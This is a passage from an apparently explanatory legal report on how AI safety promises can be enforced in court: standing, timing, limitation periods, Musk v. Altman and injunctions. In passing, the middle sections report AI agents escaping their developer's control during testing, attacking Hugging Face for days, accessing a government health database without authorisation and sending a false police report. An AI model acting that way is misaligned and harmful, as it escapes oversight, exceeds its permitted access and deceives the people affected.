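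The reasoning in Hunt is ordinary federal law. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed another suit about AI's risks to humanity, Cousart v. OpenAI, and told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The appeals court that covers both states has also been strict, ruling in April 2026 that young people suing over climate change had no standing, according to Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Grants Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

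Even the federal government has to meet the test for standing. It sued Hawaii on 30 April 2025 to stop the state from suing fossil fuel companies, and Hawaii sued the companies the next day. The *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) ended the federal case permanently. The judge agreed with Hawaii that the United States had no standing over hypothetical future effects on itself, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *News Release 2026-17* (2026). A plaintiff can therefore correctly predict what a defendant will do, and on which day, and still lack standing because the resulting injury is uncertain.

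### How far state courts differ

Hunt brought only state-law claims, which he could have filed in a Hawaii state court. He told the federal judge that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for standing. The judge did not dispute this but said that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

That test comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal judges to actual "cases" and "controversies" but does not bind state judges. California's constitution has no such clause, so its legislature largely decides who may sue and when. The Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets courts issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. A private claimant must still have lost money or property.

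California judges do consider ripeness. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Commission* (1982), the state Supreme Court used the two questions from *Abbott Laboratories* and refused to review guidelines on public access to beaches before the commission had applied them to the plaintiffs' land. Some other states follow the federal rules on standing. In March 2026, a Vermont Superior Court judge used a federal-style test in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC*. A day after Brunell filed an emergency request to stop OpenAI from altering its language model, the judge denied it.

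State judges can act quickly on a threat to a particular person. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because her former boyfriend, just released from a mental health facility, had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. The following Monday, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May. She could name the person she feared and describe what he had already done, and the order she wanted affected one account.

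A developer can sometimes move a state case to federal court, but it gains little by then proving that the plaintiff lacks federal standing, because federal law requires the judge to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. An enforcer who expects a fight over imminence is therefore usually better off starting in state court.

### Promises that a developer breaks on a known day

A claimant can avoid most of the argument about future harm by suing over a promise to do something specific by a certain time. For example, a developer that promises to publish a report before releasing a model breaks that promise if it releases the model first. The claimant does not have to predict an accident because the breach has already happened, and the dates of the release and the report may be enough to prove it.

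OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research shows how much the wording of a commitment matters. Hunt described it as 20% of the company's computational resources, but in July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team doing the research in May 2024, but the four years end in July 2027. Until then, even if someone had a contract for that computing power, OpenAI could say it still had time.

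| Promise or duty | First clear breach | What the enforcer must show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives California 21 days' written notice before its nonprofit consents to a change of control | The day it consents without notice | The date of consent and the missing letter |
| Senate Bill 53: report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | The 16th day | When the developer discovered it |
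| OpenAI spends 20% of its 2023 computing power on safety research over four years | July 2027, unless it refuses earlier | Internal records of computing use |
| OpenAI "will seek to" open-source technology "when applicable" | No definite day | That it never seriously tried |
| A developer will "be safe" | Usually the day of an accident | What safety required and that the developer fell short |

A commitment that has been broken without yet causing harm is easiest to enforce in a state court. California's Civil Code allows nominal damages, a token sum, for a breach that caused no appreciable loss. Federal courts may require actual harm. In Dinerstein v. Google (2023), a patient claimed that the University of Chicago had broken its privacy promises by giving Google his medical records with his name removed. A federal appeals court held that a breach of contract without actual harm did not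 give him standing to sue.

Suits over statutory duties can fail in the same way. Two news publishers accused OpenAI of violating copyright law by removing identifying information from their articles to train ChatGPT. A federal judge found that they had no standing to seek damages or an injunction and refused to let them try again, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). A contract partner should therefore record what a missed test cost it, such as the price of commissioning a replacement.

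### Frameworks that the developer may rewrite

A precise promise is less useful if the developer can change it. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board could approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

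Those clauses do not excuse a past breach. If a developer releases a model on Monday without a test that its framework requires, and deletes the requirement on Tuesday, it has still broken the version in force on Monday. The enforcer needs a dated copy of that version, which is a reason to archive every framework on the day it is published.

California courts have also limited how a company may withdraw a standing promise that forms part of a contract. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers job security unless its business plans changed materially, and it ended the policy six years later. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000) the California Supreme Court ruled for the company because it had kept the policy for a reasonable time, given reasonable notice and left intact any benefits employees had already earned. A customer whose contract includes a developer's framework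 could use the same conditions to challenge an overnight change, but someone who had only read the framework online could not, because they have no contract with the developer.

A contract can close this gap by naming the version that applies, for example "the framework as published on 1 June 2026". Without such a clause, the developer has promised the customer only that it will follow whatever policy it has at the time.

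### When the developer says it will break the promise

A party to a contract can sometimes sue before the other side's performance is due. In April 1852, De La Tour hired a courier, Hochster, for a European tour starting on 1 June. On 11 May, De La Tour wrote that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued on 22 May, and the court in Hochster v. De La Tour (1853) held that he did not have to wait until June. American courts adopted this rule, called anticipatory repudiation. If one side clearly refuses to perform, or makes itself unable to perform, the other may treat the contract as broken at once.

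A refusal must be definite to count as repudiation. If a chief executive tells a partner that the company will release a model on 1 March without the promised outside tests, the company has repudiated its promise. A statement that competition is forcing the company to review its testing policy is probably not definite enough.

A party that hesitates after a refusal risks losing its claim, as a racehorse owner did in Taylor v. Johnston (1975). He had booked a stallion for two mares, but the stallion's owner sold the horse and told him the deal was off. When he threatened to sue, the seller arranged for the stallion's new owners to honour the booking. They kept putting him off, so he took the mares elsewhere and sued. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because he had accepted the new arrangement, which cancelled the refusal, and the later delays were not a clear refusal. By the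 same logic, a developer could refuse to test, promise to reconsider once a partner threatens to sue, and leave the partner without a claim while the release date approaches.

If the developer hasn't refused to perform but the partner has good reason to expect a serious breach, the partner can demand an assurance that the developer will perform. If it gets no adequate answer within a reasonable time, it may treat that as a refusal. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, caps that time at 30 days. Courts differ on whether this right applies to other contracts. New York's highest court extended it to a long-term electricity contract in 1998, and the closest AI equivalent would be a long agreement to supply computing power or models. The parties can avoid a dispute over what is reasonable by writing their own deadline into the contract.

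A demand can save enough time to matter. In the invented case earlier, the breach came to light on day 60, and the judge's order came nine days after the weights went public on day 100. Suppose instead that a contract partner hears on day 30 that no outside tester has been hired, and demands an assurance within the 14 days its contract allows. The developer does not answer. With the same time to prepare the case and get an order:

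44 + 21 + 28 = 93

The order now arrives seven days before the weights are released. It could arrive sooner if the partner's lawyers drafted the case during the 14 days.

The two sides may also disagree about what a promise means before either has broken it. Either can then ask a court for a declaratory judgment, which rules on their rights but does not by itself order anyone to do anything. In MedImmune v. Genentech (2007), a drug company kept paying royalties on a patent it considered invalid, because stopping would have put its main product at risk. The Supreme Court, by eight votes to one, let it challenge the patent without first breaking the licence, because the dispute was already real and immediate and the parties had opposed interests.

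A cloud provider and an AI developer might disagree over whether a commitment to "testing before release" covers a model that the developer uses only inside the company. A judge could settle the question with a declaration while the developer still has time to do the tests. California's Code of Civil Procedure expressly allows a declaration before any breach, although a judge may decline to give one if it is not necessary or proper at the time. But neither a declaration nor the rules on repudiation helps an outsider, because the developer must owe the promise to the claimant.

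### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits took the opposite approach. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a state judge to stop the danger itself. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The nonprofits argue that five business practices are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists these as recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better ones), developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance,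 pointing to past incidents and future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They say they were injured themselves because they had to take resources away from other planned work, Swenson reported.

The nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than money. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported that the order would prohibit developing or deploying more capable systems and would prohibit letting AI systems research such systems on their own.

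The nonprofits sued in a state court, which avoided the federal test that defeated Hunt. They sued five developers, which partly answers the objection that other developers would carry on, although Chinese companies and smaller American ones still would. They also have evidence that Hunt lacked. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite the July hack, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

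They also quote the developers' own leaders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. This was a personal estimate for the whole future of AI, with no date. Although 25% sounds like a substantial risk by any legal standard, the estimate does not show which company would cause the harm or what order would prevent it.

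The developers can argue that the nonprofits' spending does not count as lost money, that no law forbids building a more capable model, and that in Senate Bill 53 the legislature chose to make them publish and follow safety frameworks rather than ban the models. But in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999), the California Supreme Court said that a defendant is protected if a statute permits its conduct or bars the lawsuit. The legislature's failure to prohibit the conduct is not enough. However, California appeal courts have let judges decline unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, and ordering a halt to frontier AI would be a very large policy choice.

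Nuisance law raises another difficulty, because in California a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused that person a special injury. The nonprofits may reply that they are using nuisance only to show that the practices are unlawful, and that the Unfair Competition Law has its own rule on who may sue. The word "deploying" could also be a problem, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that escaped in July.

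In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raised the question of whether anyone could sue before a disaster, and lawyers were already doubtful. By 13 November, no defendant had responded in court and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit, so the first ruling on whether the case is too early is unlikely before 2027.

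Other plaintiffs have focused on what already happened in July. In September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court over its agents' attack on the platform Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI already knew the agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general sued on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and contrasts it with OpenAI's public assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state can therefore argue that the assurances were false without predicting anything.

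The Straits Times reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI replied that the state was targeting a problem "every major AI lab" faces. That reply may help OpenAI against the state, but it is awkward while the nonprofits' case against five developers is pending.

If the judge finds a general halt too speculative, the nonprofits could ask for something narrower, such as an order barring developers from testing agents with hacking skills until an outside expert has checked that the agents cannot reach the internet. The judge could then prevent a repeat of July without deciding whether AI is likely to destroy humanity.

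## Filing before it is too late

Hunt lost because the harms he feared had not happened yet. A claimant who waits until the harms happen can also lose, under a statute of limitations or laches. A claim filed after the statutory deadline fails even if the delay did not harm the defendant. Laches has no fixed deadline, but the defendant must prove that the wait was unreasonable and harmed the defendant, for example because a witness died or the defendant kept investing in the project. In California, the defendant does not have to prove harm if it proves that the claimant went along with the conduct.

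Laches is mainly a risk for claims that ask a court to order or undo an action, or to enforce a trust. These claims matter most for AI commitments, so an enforcer often has to meet both deadlines.

In California, the fixed period is two years for claims on an unwritten contract, three years for fraud, and four years for claims on a written contract or under the Unfair Competition Law. Delaware generally allows three years for contract claims. Its Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes between shareholders and directors, also uses three years as a guide when it applies laches, and departs from it only in unusual circumstances.

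### When the clock starts

A limitation period normally starts once everything the claimant must prove has happened. For a contract claim, it starts at the breach, even if the breach has not hurt anyone. If a developer skips a promised test, the four-year period to sue can therefore run out while a contract partner is still waiting for the actual harm that a federal court may require. That partner should sue in a California state court.

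Under the discovery rule, the limitation period starts when the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to discover it, and suspicion can be enough. In Jolly v. Eli Lilly (1988), a woman believed by 1978 that a drug her mother took in pregnancy had injured her, but she did not know which company had made it. She sued in 1981, after a ruling in another case let victims sue the manufacturers together. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late, because someone who suspects wrongdoing has to investigate and a helpful change in the law does not restart the limitation period. Anyone waiting for an appeal court to settle whether AI safety promises are enforceable could lose the right to sue in the same way.

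If the defendant hides the wrong, the limitation period does not run until the claimant discovers it or should have discovered it. Claimants also get more time when the defendant announces a breach in advance. In Romano v. Rockwell (1996), an employer told a worker in 1988 that he would lose his job in 1991. The California Supreme Court held that the time for his contract claim ran from the day he lost the job. A customer who hears that a developer will skip a promised test next year can therefore wait for the release without using up the limitation period.

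When a breach repeats, each instance can have its own filing deadline. Jamshid Aryeh, who ran a copying business, leased machines from Canon and noticed in 2002 that the company was charging him for test copies its own technicians had made. He did not sue until January 2008, and the limit was four years. In Aryeh v. Canon (2013), the California Supreme Court treated each monthly bill as a separate wrong with its own four-year limit, so Aryeh could sue over all but the oldest charges. He could not revive his claim to those by calling the series one continuing wrong, because he had known about it from the start.

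A developer that promises an outside test before every release commits a new breach each time it skips one. A customer who ignored the first omission can still sue over the fifth. But a charity that hands its main assets to a business usually does so once, and the lasting effects of that transfer do not restart the limitations period.

### Laches inside the statutory period

A defendant may still argue that a claimant who met the fixed deadline waited too long. Paula Petrella inherited her father's rights in a 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta, which she said was the basis for the film *Raging Bull*. Her lawyer complained to the studio MGM in 1998, and she sued in 2009. The Copyright Act allows three years to sue and, as in Aryeh, each new infringement has its own period, so she asked only for relief from 2006 onward. Two lower courts ruled that her delay barred the claim under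 the doctrine of laches.

In Petrella v. MGM (2014), the US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Congress had already set a time limit for suing, so judges could not use laches to shorten it for damages claims. But the majority said a long delay could still limit an injunction from the outset in extraordinary circumstances. Its example was a copyright owner who knew a builder was copying his architectural designs, but sued to have the houses torn down only after people were living in many of them.

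An AI enforcer is more likely to be in that copyright owner's position than in Petrella's. Suppose a developer releases a model without a promised test, and a claimant who knows this waits two years before asking a judge to order its withdrawal. By then hospitals and banks may have built systems on the model. The claimant could still recover damages, because the four-year deadline for suing on a written contract has not passed, but the delay has made it much harder to get the model withdrawn. State judges applying state law also do not have to follow *Petrella*, which interprets a federal statute.

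Governments have more protection against laches. The US Supreme Court has long held that laches does not bind the federal government when it enforces public rights. California courts rarely let a defendant use laches against a public body if that would defeat an important policy adopted for the public's benefit. A state that sues under federal law may lose this protection. In December 2020, more than 40 states challenged Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram and 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. A federal judge dismissed those claims for delay, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission challenged the same purchases on the same day, and its case went to trial. A state attorney general enforcing an AI commitment therefore has good reason to rely on state law.

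### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court in Oakland on 5 August 2024. He added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November.

The jury had three claims before it. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation of breaching a charitable trust, and he accused them and OpenAI's business arm of unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors to apply a three-year limit to the trust claim and to the claim against Microsoft, and a two-year limit to unjust enrichment. Counting back from the filing dates gives a cutoff date for each claim:

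Trust: 5 August 2024 − 3 years = 5 August 2021

Unjust enrichment: 5 August 2024 − 2 years = 5 August 2022

Microsoft: 14 November 2024 − 3 years = 14 November 2021

Musk's claim was too late if he knew or should have known about it before the relevant date. The two sides disagreed about which event should have made him aware of it. The table shows how the three-year limit applies to the trust claim.

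| Event | Deadline if the clock started then | Musk's filing on 5 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit company | March 2022 | More than two years late |
| July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2022 | Two years late |
| September 2020: Musk complains in public about Microsoft | September 2023 | Over ten months late |
| March 2021: Microsoft invests a further $2 billion | March 2024 | Over four months late |
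| January 2023: Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2026 | 17 months to spare |

OpenAI had plenty of evidence for the earlier dates. In its April counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, with himself as chief executive and majority owner, and had told his wealth manager to incorporate one. When the other founders refused, he proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI added that he turned down a stake in the capped-profit company and never objected to it.

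Other documents supported this account. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote only to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

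Musk answered that he had been suspicious but not certain. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and that Altman and Brockman then reassured him. He said that a capped profit did not violate the nonprofit's goal. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) reports that Musk also testified that after he complained in 2020, Altman texted him that OpenAI was keeping to its nonprofit mission.

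Some of the facts were also hard for outsiders to see. The judge's January 2026 order, which FindLaw published, records that OpenAI set the profit cap above $250 billion and moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, into the new company. No evidence suggested that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer. Altman had told him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Brockman wrote in private notes from November 2017 that if OpenAI became a for-profit within three months of promising otherwise, "then it was a lie".

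Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the 2023 deal was "a horse of a different color". Microsoft could take up to $60 billion from it, a limit that would rise by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases it would be:

$60 billion × 1.2^10 ≈ $372 billion

The judge twice declined to rule on the deadline before trial because when Musk should have known was a question of fact. OpenAI had not always treated the deadline as its best argument. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's fraud and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late, but it challenged the trust claim only by disputing Musk's standing and whether a trust existed. Musk's two fraud claims survived that motion but were not on the verdict form.

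The verdict form in Musk v. OpenAI had eight questions, beginning with whether the claims were filed in time, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that both main claims were filed too late. That finding required them to skip the other questions, Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains. The judge had already begun hearing evidence on remedies, and a clerk interrupted Musk's damages expert to announce the verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

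The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding. She adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, which depended on the trust claim. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she ruled orally and promised a brief written ruling.

Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached it. The jurors never reached two of OpenAI's other defences, laches and "unclean hands", the argument that Musk's own misconduct should disqualify him. Musk complained that he had lost "on a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision substantive and said Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The verdict form gave only a yes or no for each claim, so it does not show which event the jurors thought should have alerted him or whether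 they accepted Savitt's account of his motives.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeals court will overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if the finding is clearly wrong. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she suggested an appeal would be difficult for that reason.

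The advisory jury may matter less on appeal than it did at trial. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings, so her written ruling is important.

Musk would do better to argue an error of law, because appeals judges decide legal questions afresh. He could argue that the 2023 deal was a separate breach that started its own three-year filing period, as each bill did in *Aryeh*. OpenAI could answer that the deal only continued a course he had known about since 2019. Musk's lawyers would also need to have raised the argument at trial, because appeals courts usually refuse to hear new ones.

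He may also have to wait to appeal. The January order left several claims for a second phase, including OpenAI's counterclaims and the antitrust claims by Musk and his AI company. A party can ordinarily appeal only after the judge has resolved every claim, unless she certifies part of the case for an earlier appeal.

### Too early at each step, too late at the end

If a developer changes course slowly and in public, one judge may rule that a claim came too early and another that it came too late. In theory this cannot happen, because the time limit for filing should not start until the claim is complete. But the judges look at the same events at different times. A judge who hears the claim early asks whether enough has happened, while one who hears it late asks, with hindsight, when the claimant should have seen where things were going.

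Suppose a developer promises by contract that safety research will remain "a major part" of its computing budget. The share starts at 20%, and the developer cuts it by three percentage points every January from 2027 until it reaches 5% in 2031. A judge in 2027 would probably say that 17% is still a major part. A claimant with a three-year limit who sues in July 2031 can challenge the last three cuts, from 14% to 5%. But the developer will argue that the breach happened in January 2028, when the share fell to 14%, and that everything since has been the same breach.

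A precise promise removes most of this problem. If the contract said "at least 15%", the breach would occur in January 2028, and neither side could reasonably dispute the date.

*Musk v. Altman* has some of these features. OpenAI changed in stages from 2018 to 2025, and Musk argued that the change was too gradual for him to notice the breach until 2023. The judge thought a reasonable jury could believe him. He might also have struggled to win in 2019, because the nonprofit still controlled the new company, returns were capped, and the investors had agreed that the mission came first.

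But a suit in 2019 would not have been premature. The new company existed, the staff and technology were moving into it, and Musk had the draft terms. If he had objected in 2017, when he was still co-chair of the board, he could have relied on *Holt*, which let trustees sue over a threatened breach. His case in 2019 would have been weak, but he could still have sued, demanded documents and found out whether the facts were worse than the announcement, as claimants routinely do. His later suit uncovered Brockman's notes and the size of the profit cap.

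The case is therefore better evidence of one claimant's delay than of an unfair rule. OpenAI's explanation for the delay is plausible, since Musk was silent while OpenAI was short of money and sued after ChatGPT had succeeded and he had founded a rival, xAI. He was also better informed than most donors, who do not receive draft term sheets from the chief executive.

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in a public blog post, and a developer could argue that such a post gives every donor reason to investigate from that day. On that argument, the more openly a developer changes course, the sooner the time to object runs out. People who care about a commitment should read the developer's announcements and assume that the time limit has started to run, even when the developer promises that nothing important will change.

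### Keeping a claim alive

The cheapest protection is a dated letter that names the promise, describes the apparent breach and asks for a written answer by a set date. The letter doesn't stop the limitation period from running, but it makes it hard for the developer to argue later that the claimant accepted the change, which matters for laches. It can also hurt the claimant, because it is evidence of what they knew when they wrote it. If Musk had written in March 2019 that OpenAI was betraying its mission, he would have had until March 2022 to sue and could not have argued that he discovered the breach later.

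A reply can also help the claimant, because in California a defendant whose conduct reasonably leads someone to delay suing may lose the right to rely on the deadline. A general assurance of loyalty to the mission is probably too vague to have this effect. A statement that no assets will move before a certain date, or that the claimant can safely wait for a review to finish, would help much more.

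In a tolling agreement, the developer promises not to count a certain period when arguing that the claimant sued too late, and the claimant promises not to sue during that period. California's Code of Civil Procedure requires such a waiver to be written and signed, and allows it to extend the deadline by up to four years, with renewals. A developer may accept one to avoid a public lawsuit while it is raising money or preparing to sell shares. The agreement should cover laches as well as statutes of limitations, and should name every company involved. Musk's suit listed more than 20 OpenAI entities, and Microsoft's cutoff was 101 days later than OpenAI's.

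Tolling pauses only the legal deadline. The developer can still release the model or close the deal while the two sides are talking, so the claimant should also ask it to promise a stated number of days' notice before doing anything irreversible. If the developer refuses, the claimant should sue.

A plaintiff can seek a declaratory judgment before any limitation period has started. The California Supreme Court held in Maguire v. Hibernia Savings & Loan (1944) that lapse of time does not bar a declaratory claim if the obligation has not yet been broken. After a breach, the claim for a declaration expires at the same time as the claim to enforce the promise. An early ruling on what a promise covers would also fix the date of any later breach.

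A claimant who cannot get a tolling agreement can file a suit and ask the judge to pause it. That preserves the filing date as long as the claimant doesn't abandon the case. When Musk dropped his state suit, his filing date moved from February to August 2024. With the February date, Microsoft's March 2021 investment would have fallen within the three-year period. This would have helped him only if the jurors thought that investment was what should have alerted him, and the 2019 and 2020 evidence against him was stronger.

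A claimant who files in the wrong court may still be able to sue in the right one. In Addison v. State of California (1978), the plaintiffs sued in federal court, which dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The California Supreme Court did not count the time spent in federal court against them, since they had acted in good faith and the defendants had known about the claim from the start. A claimant whose federal case is dismissed as premature should still refile quickly rather than rely on a judge to excuse the delay.

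The form of the original promise matters as well. According to Fortune (2025), Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, and his lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that the relationship was "built on trust". A written contract would have given him four years:

5 August 2024 − 4 years = 5 August 2020

That would still have excluded the 2019 restructuring. But if the contract had required OpenAI to keep its technology open, Musk could have sued over the exclusive GPT-3 licence that OpenAI granted in September 2020.

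All these steps depend on knowing the dates. An enforcer should keep a calendar of every event that could start a clock, and use the earliest date that the developer could plausibly argue for. These are examples under California's usual periods:

| Event that may start the clock | Possible claim | Limit | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recapitalisation, 28 October 2025 | Unjust enrichment, as in Musk's case | 2 years | 28 October 2027 |
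| The same | Breach of charitable trust, by a donor who attached conditions | 3 years | 28 October 2028 |
| The attack by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Unfair competition, by a victim that lost money | 4 years | July 2030 |
| End of OpenAI's four-year computing pledge, July 2027 | Breach of a written contract, if anyone has one | 4 years | July 2031 |

The first two dates assume that the recapitalisation was a new breach. OpenAI could argue that it only completed the 2019 change, in which case a donor's time to sue may have run out years ago. The calendar also needs a column for the date after which the harm can't be undone. The legal deadline may well come before that date for a transfer of charitable assets, but it almost never will for model weights, because a claimant with four years to sue over a missing test may have only a few weeks before the developer publishes the weights.

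## Getting a court order in time

The jury in Musk's case gave its verdict 21 months after he filed in federal court, but a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. An enforcer who wants to prevent something irreversible therefore has to ask for an interim injunction, an order that preserves the status quo until the judge decides the case. Federal courts call it a preliminary injunction, and Florida's courts call it a temporary injunction.

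In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side. It lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it. Hulk Hogan's estate asked for one against a radio host on 2 September 2025 and got it two days later, but the judge then refused a longer injunction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). State rules are similar. In Brunell's case over changes to ChatGPT, the ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary required sworn, specific facts showing that the injury would happen before OpenAI could answer.

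### What the claimant has to prove

The federal test comes from Winter v. NRDC (2008). Environmental groups wanted limits on the US Navy's sonar training off southern California, because sonar can injure whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy and said that a claimant must show four things:

- The claimant will probably win the case.
- Without the order, the claimant will probably suffer irreparable harm.
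- The balance of hardships favours the claimant.
- The order is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court considered the lower courts' standard, a "possibility" of irreparable harm, too weak. The Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The majority added that the Navy's need for trained crews outweighed the groups' interests even if the harm was likely.

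Losing a trade secret or a life is irreparable harm, but losing money usually is not. This is a problem for advocacy groups, because a later payment can repair the financial loss that lets them sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. They have to persuade the judge to give weight to the danger to everyone else.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, applies the test on a sliding scale. In Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell (2011), it held that a claimant who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favour. The claimant must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order is in the public interest. California's state judges also use a sliding scale, weighing the strength of the case together with the harm to each side. Florida's judges require a substantial likelihood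 of success.

### The bond and the cost of hesitating

A federal claimant normally has to post a bond, which pays the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Suppose that holding back a release costs a developer $2 million a day and the trial is 150 days away:

$2 million × 150 = $300 million

A bonding company that charged 1% would want $3 million for a $300 million bond, and probably collateral too. Few nonprofits could pay that. Judges in the Ninth Circuit may set a token bond, and sometimes do in public interest cases. But a wrongly restrained defendant usually can't recover more than the bond, so a token bond leaves the developer to bear the loss.

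Waiting also weakens a request for an urgent order, long before laches or a limitation period defeats the claim. In Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing (1985), a newspaper sought a preliminary injunction against a rival's exclusive contracts for comics and columns after those contracts had been in place for years. The Ninth Circuit held that a long delay implies a lack of urgency. Delay counts for less if the harm is getting worse, and an enforcer can justify a delay by showing that the developer hid the breach.

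Delay can also hurt defendants. In June 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for devices. In March 2026 she refused to postpone a hearing on a longer ban because OpenAI had waited more than six months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026).

### Why judges prefer to keep things as they are

An interim order is meant to keep a dispute from becoming moot before trial. A judge who orders a defendant to change something gives the claimant much of what it would get by winning, on untested evidence. An order to leave things as they are is also easier to reverse and supervise than an order to change them.

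The Ninth Circuit applied this preference to online material in Garcia v. Google (2015). An actress said a director had tricked her into appearing in an anti-Islam film, and in 2014 a three-judge panel ordered Google to take the film off YouTube. About 15 months later a larger panel reversed the order because she had not shown that the law and the facts clearly favoured her, as a claimant must when she asks a court to change the current situation rather than preserve it.

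In California the difference also determines whether an order stays in force during an appeal. The state Supreme Court explained in Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors (2021) that an appeal automatically suspends an order requiring a defendant to change the present state, but not an order that forbids a change. A developer could therefore suspend an order to withdraw a model by appealing, while an order not to publish its weights would stay in force unless a court suspended it. This makes O in the timing condition much larger for an order to withdraw.

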